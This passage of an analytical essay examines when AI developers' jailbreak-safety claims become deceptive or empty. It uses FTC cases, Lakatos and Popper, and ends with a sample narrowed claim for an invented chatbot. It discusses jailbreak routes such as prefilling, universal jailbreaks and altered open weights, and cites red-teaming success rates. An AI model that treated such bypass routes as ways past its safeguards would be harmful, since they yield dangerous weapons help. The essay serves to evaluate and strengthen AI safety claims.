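Older consumer protection law also applies to what developers say about safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC judges the overall impression, so a claim can be deceptive even if every sentence is true.

Kraft, for example, advertised that each of its cheese slices contained five ounces of milk, and stressed how much children need calcium. Each slice took five ounces of milk to make, but processing removed about 30 percent of the calcium. The FTC found that the advertisements implied the slices had as much calcium as the milk, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision in 1992. Kraft had added the true figure to some advertisements, but the FTC thought consumers were unlikely to notice or understand it.

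Snapchat's case is closer to a jailbreak. The company advertised that users' messages would disappear, but recipients could save them with several simple workarounds. The FTC charged Snapchat with deception in 2014, and the company settled. The recipients had saved the messages deliberately, but this didn't excuse Snapchat, because of what it had advertised.

State attorneys general enforce similar laws. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, and many of their allegations resemble those that states had made against Meta, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

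Under the FTC's standard, Anthropic's phrase "safe for general use" means what its audience would reasonably take it to mean. Few customers would think it meant that no expert could get a forbidden answer from Fable 5, so the jailbreak that prompted the June export controls is weak evidence of deception. Customers might well think it meant that ordinary users wouldn't get dangerous help. If that were false, an admission about universal jailbreaks further down the page wouldn't necessarily correct the impression.

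Test results can also mislead. For example, if testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, customers might conclude that an attacker would need at least that long to find one.

The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a claim when making it. A jailbreak discovered later doesn't make an honest, well-tested claim deceptive in retrospect. But if the company keeps repeating the claim after learning about the jailbreak, its earlier tests may no longer be a reasonable basis.

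## When does narrowing a claim make it clearer, and when does it empty it?

When someone gets harmful output from a model, its developer can accept that the safety claim was false or reply that the claim never covered that kind of attack. The reply may be true. Anthropic, for example, had excluded non-universal jailbreaks from its ASL-3 claim before releasing Claude Opus 4 to the public. But a developer could give the same reply after every attack, and then nothing the model did would make the claim false.

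### Monsters and conditions

Mathematicians have had the same trouble with theorems. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, describes an imaginary class that is discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, the class believes that for every polyhedron:

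**V − E + F = 2**

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents a proof, but a pupil then thinks of a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hole inside it. This has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

Another pupil, Delta, replies that the hollow cube is a "monster" and not a polyhedron. His classmates find two triangular pyramids that share an edge, a star-shaped solid and a picture frame, for which V − E + F is 3, −6 and 0. Delta keeps adding clauses to his definitions to exclude them, and maintains that he is only explaining what the words always meant. One exasperated pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as any system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2, which would end the argument by ruling out every counterexample.

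Lakatos calls Delta's method monster-barring, and his footnotes show that real mathematicians used it. Ludwig Schläfli rejected the star-shaped solid because the formula was false for it. Yet some of the monsters were ordinary objects. Two mathematicians got the idea of nested cubes from mineral collections, where they had seen one crystal enclosed in another.

In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, Lakatos has a pupil called Beta accept the counterexamples and list them as exceptions. Beta says the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, but the teacher reminds him of the joined pyramids. Beta then narrows the claim to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The teacher objects that this may exclude many solids for which the formula is true, and that Beta still can't be sure he has excluded every exception.

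The teacher prefers to find which step of the proof failed. The first step is to imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber, cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. This works for a cube but not for a picture frame, so the teacher adds a condition that limits the theorem to solids that can be stretched flat in this way. When a cube with a smaller cube on top refutes the new version, he finds another faulty step and adds a condition about the faces.

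Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation, a lemma being a step in a proof. Gregory Currie expresses it in logical form as a change from "every P is Q" to "every P′ is Q", where P′ stands for the premises that the proof used. Anyone can check whether a solid meets the teacher's conditions without calculating V − E + F. The conditions also come from the proof, so the class learns something about why the formula holds.

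A developer that has an argument for a safety claim can also narrow the claim by making one of the argument's premises a condition. Anthropic argued that making a biological weapon takes a long series of answers, so a jailbreak that yields only one is of little use. Its exclusion of non-universal jailbreaks rests on that premise, which a critic can dispute. If Anthropic had merely called such attacks unrealistic, a critic would have much less to dispute.

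### Changes that only protect a theory

Karl Popper objected to scientists who rescued a theory from every failed prediction by adjusting something else. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he calls the observations that would contradict a theory its potential falsifiers. A theory's assertions concern only these observations, so a theory with no potential falsifiers has no content about the world. He accepted a new supporting hypothesis only if it did not make the theory less testable.

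This rule would forbid almost any narrowing of a safety claim, because each exclusion removes some potential falsifiers. Popper was more lenient about definitions. He let scientists change one if the change was useful, but they then had to re-examine the theory as if it were new, and he prohibited "surreptitious alterations of usage". So a developer may narrow a claim after an attack, as long as it admits the old claim failed and tests the new one.

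A developer can also make up for an exclusion by adding another claim that could turn out to be false. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it said it believed it could fix jailbreaks rapidly by generating similar ones and training a new classifier on them. Finding a serious jailbreak would not count against that statement, but a long delay in fixing it would.

Popper's rules can't remove the Duhem–Quine problem. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that scientists can test hypotheses only in groups. A developer can therefore always blame a failed test on another assumption, such as that the user was acting in good faith.

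### Five tests for an exclusion

These questions help to distinguish an honest limit from an excuse.

1. Did the developer publish the exclusion before the attack? Someone who writes it afterwards knows which result it has to explain away. A late exclusion may still be a sensible part of the next claim, but it can't rescue the previous one.
2. Does it name a kind of access or attacker? If it does, an outsider can decide whether an attack is covered before learning whether the attack worked. An exclusion of "abnormal use" lets the developer decide afterwards.
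3. Can the remaining claim still fail? A developer could exclude everyone who has used a chatbot before. That names a kind of attacker, but hardly anyone would be left to prove the claim wrong.
4. Do the excluded attackers exist among real users? This doesn't affect whether the claim is true, but it does affect how much the claim reveals about the danger.
5. Does the public wording match the technical wording? Customers and officials act on the public version, and few of them read the footnotes.

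The pupil's joke definition has an exact counterpart for AI models. Suppose a developer removes a set of inputs X from the domain D in the earlier formula:

**For every x in D but not in X: P(H(y) = 1 | x, W) ≤ e**

If a safety claim excludes every input for which the probability of harm exceeds the claim's limit, it is true of every model, including one with no safety training. A developer wouldn't openly make such a claim, but it comes close if it dismisses each successful jailbreak as misuse and never names a successful attack that would count against the claim.

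A safety claim that excludes only a few attackers can still leave out many of the successful attacks. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a weapon. The ordinary chat window is used by 990 of them, and its safeguards stop 99 percent. The other ten use a route that the claim excludes and that has no safeguards. About ten people succeed by each route, so the claim leaves out 1 percent of the attackers but about half of the successes. More attackers may switch to the easier route once they hear of it.

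### Four exclusions

The table applies these questions to four exclusions. For prefilling and altered weights, the answers assume that a developer has stated the exclusion plainly.

| Exclusion | Published before the attack? | Names access or attacker? | Can the rest fail? | Excluded attackers among users? | Public wording matches? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-universal jailbreaks under ASL-3 | Yes | Partly: it names a kind of technique | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
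| The Fable 5 bypass, as a "minor" jailbreak | Partly | No: it depends on the output | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prefilling, where the provider offers it | Only if stated at release | Yes | Yes | Yes: paying customers | Only if advertisements mention it |
| Altered copies of open weights | Only if stated at release | Yes | Yes, for the original weights | Yes | For "refuses", but not for "safe to publish" |

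The ASL-3 exclusion narrows the claim well. Its weakest point is that nobody can tell whether a jailbreak is universal without trying it on many questions, and people may disagree about how many it has to work on. They may also disagree about how much a single answer on a project's hardest step matters, which biosecurity experts can judge better than people studying the wording.

Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards in a way that makes the exclusion unnecessary. Their testers work through a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many requests each tester has got answered against the hours spent. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. A jailbreak that works on only one request therefore counts only for that request. This method still treats all requests as equally important, so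 a developer would have to give extra weight to those about the hardest steps.

The Fable 5 bypass is the most disputed of the four. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said it had made clear at launch that safeguards across the industry were vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. But it didn't publish its division of jailbreaks into minor, narrow harmful and universal ones until 30 June, when it classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. A sympathetic reader could say that the company was spelling out what it had meant all along, but a sceptic could reply that Delta defended his definitions of a polyhedron in the same way.

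One way to decide is to ask what a careful reader of the launch post would have predicted before hearing of Amazon's report. That reader would probably have expected some trick to make the model identify simple, known flaws, but not write code that exploits one, because the post said the classifiers covered exploitation. The later explanation is therefore a fair reading of the launch post, except for the exploit.

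Anthropic's public wording is harder to defend. On launch day, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was confident the guardrails would "ensure" that dangerous skills stayed out of the wrong hands, though the product manager it quoted had said only that the company felt "more confident". The next day, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quoted the company as saying the safeguards were "robust enough for a general release". Anthropic isn't responsible for every journalist's paraphrase, but a company that describes a model as "safe for general use" should expect people to hear a guarantee.

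By 30 June, Anthropic was writing that the safeguards made Fable 5 "safer for general use". This claim is more modest and almost certainly true. It is also harder to refute, because it doesn't specify what Fable 5 is safer than. If the comparison is with the same model without safeguards, nearly any filter would make it true.

Excluding prefilling from a safety claim can be reasonable for one product and misleading for another. In FAR.AI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the rate of harmful help was tiny on direct requests but almost 100 percent with prefilling. A developer could truthfully report the first figure and exclude prefilling. That would be misleading if it sells prefilling to anyone with an account, because the claim would leave out a feature its own customers can use. If it has removed the feature, the exclusion matters mainly in case someone steals the weights.

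Publishing the figures with and without prefilling side by side would be honest, and a business choosing a model for a chat window would know which one to use. Some would then accept a safety claim that excludes prefilling, even where the developer sells access to it, but publishing both figures wouldn't make the product less dangerous to the public.

Whether a developer can exclude altered weights depends on its argument for safety. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes "inability arguments", in which a developer argues that its system isn't capable of causing unacceptable harm. The developer has to show that the system fails at test tasks even after being fine-tuned to do them, and that it will remain incapable as people modify it. Excluding altered copies would remove a premise that the argument needs. A developer that relies on refusals can exclude those copies without losing a premise, but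 it shouldn't present its claim about refusals as a claim about what the model can do.

People also disagree about whether dangerous altered copies are a reason to keep weights private. Clymer and colleagues mention the argument that open models could offset their danger by making society more resilient, though they leave it out of their own safety case. Someone who accepts this argument can support releasing a model while admitting that altered copies will do some harm. It would be accurate to call that model "worth publishing" rather than "safe to publish", which hides the harm that the benefits are supposed to outweigh.

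### Easy attackers

If developers have to specify the attacker in a safety claim, they can choose a weak one. A company could test its model against beginners, publish an excellent result and let readers assume the model would also withstand experts. This does happen by accident, because weak attackers take fewer resources to simulate.

Outsiders can reduce the problem by choosing the attacker themselves and using the same one on every model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that includes a test of whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that organises public jailbreaking competitions, gives the chance that a jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical weapon. In November 2026 that chance was 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

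These comparisons are useful, but an attacker who tries only once is very easy to defend against. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of success after 12 tries on the Google model and 50 on the OpenAI one. Real attempts aren't independent, because a person learns from failures and a company may close the account, so the true numbers could be higher or lower.

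The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a shared rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes criteria close to those in Anthropic's draft severity scale. A common scale makes it harder for one company to invent a flattering one, though the industry could still choose a lenient one.

Clymer and colleagues offer a better safeguard against developers considering only easy attackers. They require the developer to justify leaving the others out. Their safety case concerns novices, but one of its main claims is that the product can cause the harm in question only by helping novices along a particular route. If experts could also use it to cause that harm, the argument fails. The testers must also be more capable on average than the novices they stand in for, and have good incentives to succeed. After release,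 the testers keep working and look for techniques on social media and black markets, as attackers would.

That first requirement is demanding. Anthropic broadened Fable 5's biology safeguards partly because it was worried about well-resourced attackers. A developer with that worry couldn't honestly present a safety case that covers only novices as complete, but it could make a narrower claim about novices and say that the risk from other people is unresolved.

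### Attackers that no model withstands

If every attack counts against a safety claim, the claim is false of every current model, if only because anyone who holds the weights can retrain it. Those who favour this standard want to leave developers no room for excuses, but under it Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 would both fail, despite the wide gap between them in FAR.AI's tests. FAR.AI could rank them in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* only because it had fixed the attacker's methods and measured their cost.

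A buyer choosing between products therefore needs a limited claim. Developers would also have less incentive to prevent jailbreaks if making them a hundred times harder earned the same verdict as doing nothing.

But a standard that every model fails can still be the right one for some decisions. If one successful attack could kill a million people, a government may reasonably care less about which model is hardest to break than about the fact that all of them can be broken. It might then restrict access to the most capable models or spend more on defences outside the model. Developers can provide both kinds of information by publishing a limited claim and admitting that stronger attackers would succeed, roughly as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5.

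### A claim in full

The claim below is about an chatbot called Heron, which is invented, as are all the figures. The budget and the scale for grading answers come from Clymer and colleagues. The claim requires a second tester to repeat any refutation because Popper thought that a few stray observations shouldn't overturn a theory but a reproducible effect should.

The 40 hours in the claim measure effort, which may or may not deter an attacker. Clymer and colleagues compare the time attackers lose to the safeguards with the time the model would save them. Someone who expects a chatbot to save six months of work might gladly spend a week getting past its filters, so Heron's developer would need a further argument to call the remaining risk low.

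> This claim covers version 4 of the Heron chatbot, with its filters and account checks switched on, from 1 March to 31 August 2027, and lapses if the company changes the model or weakens the filters. A novice who wants to make a biological weapon capable of mass killing will need at least 40 hours to get substantial help from Heron. A novice has little or no training in biology and less than $30,000 to spend, but may be highly skilled at jailbreaking and can send anything that the public website or programming interface accepts. Outside biosecurity experts wrote 60 secret test questions and marked five that concern the hardest steps. Substantial help means answers to at least 45 of the 60, or to any one of those five, that are at least half as useful as Heron's answers without safeguards. The company paid 12 experienced jailbreakers to spend up to 100 hours each on this task, with a large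 bonus for success. One succeeded, after 62 hours, and the company has since blocked the technique. The company set the figure at 40 hours because real attackers will outnumber the testers. The claim does not cover other kinds of weapon, trained biologists, governments, or anyone who has a copy of the weights, and the company expects that some of these people could get dangerous help. The company does not offer prefilling or fine-tuning for Heron, but if a novice finds a way to do either, the result counts against the claim. Once someone publishes or reports a working technique, novices may be able to copy it in minutes. The company will block it within seven days, and the 40-hour figure does not apply to that technique in the meantime. The claim is false if anyone with a novice's access and budget gets substantial help in under 40 hours and a second tester repeats the result, or if a published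 or reported technique still works after seven days. The company may advertise that Heron makes it hard for beginners to get help with biological weapons, but not that Heron is safe.
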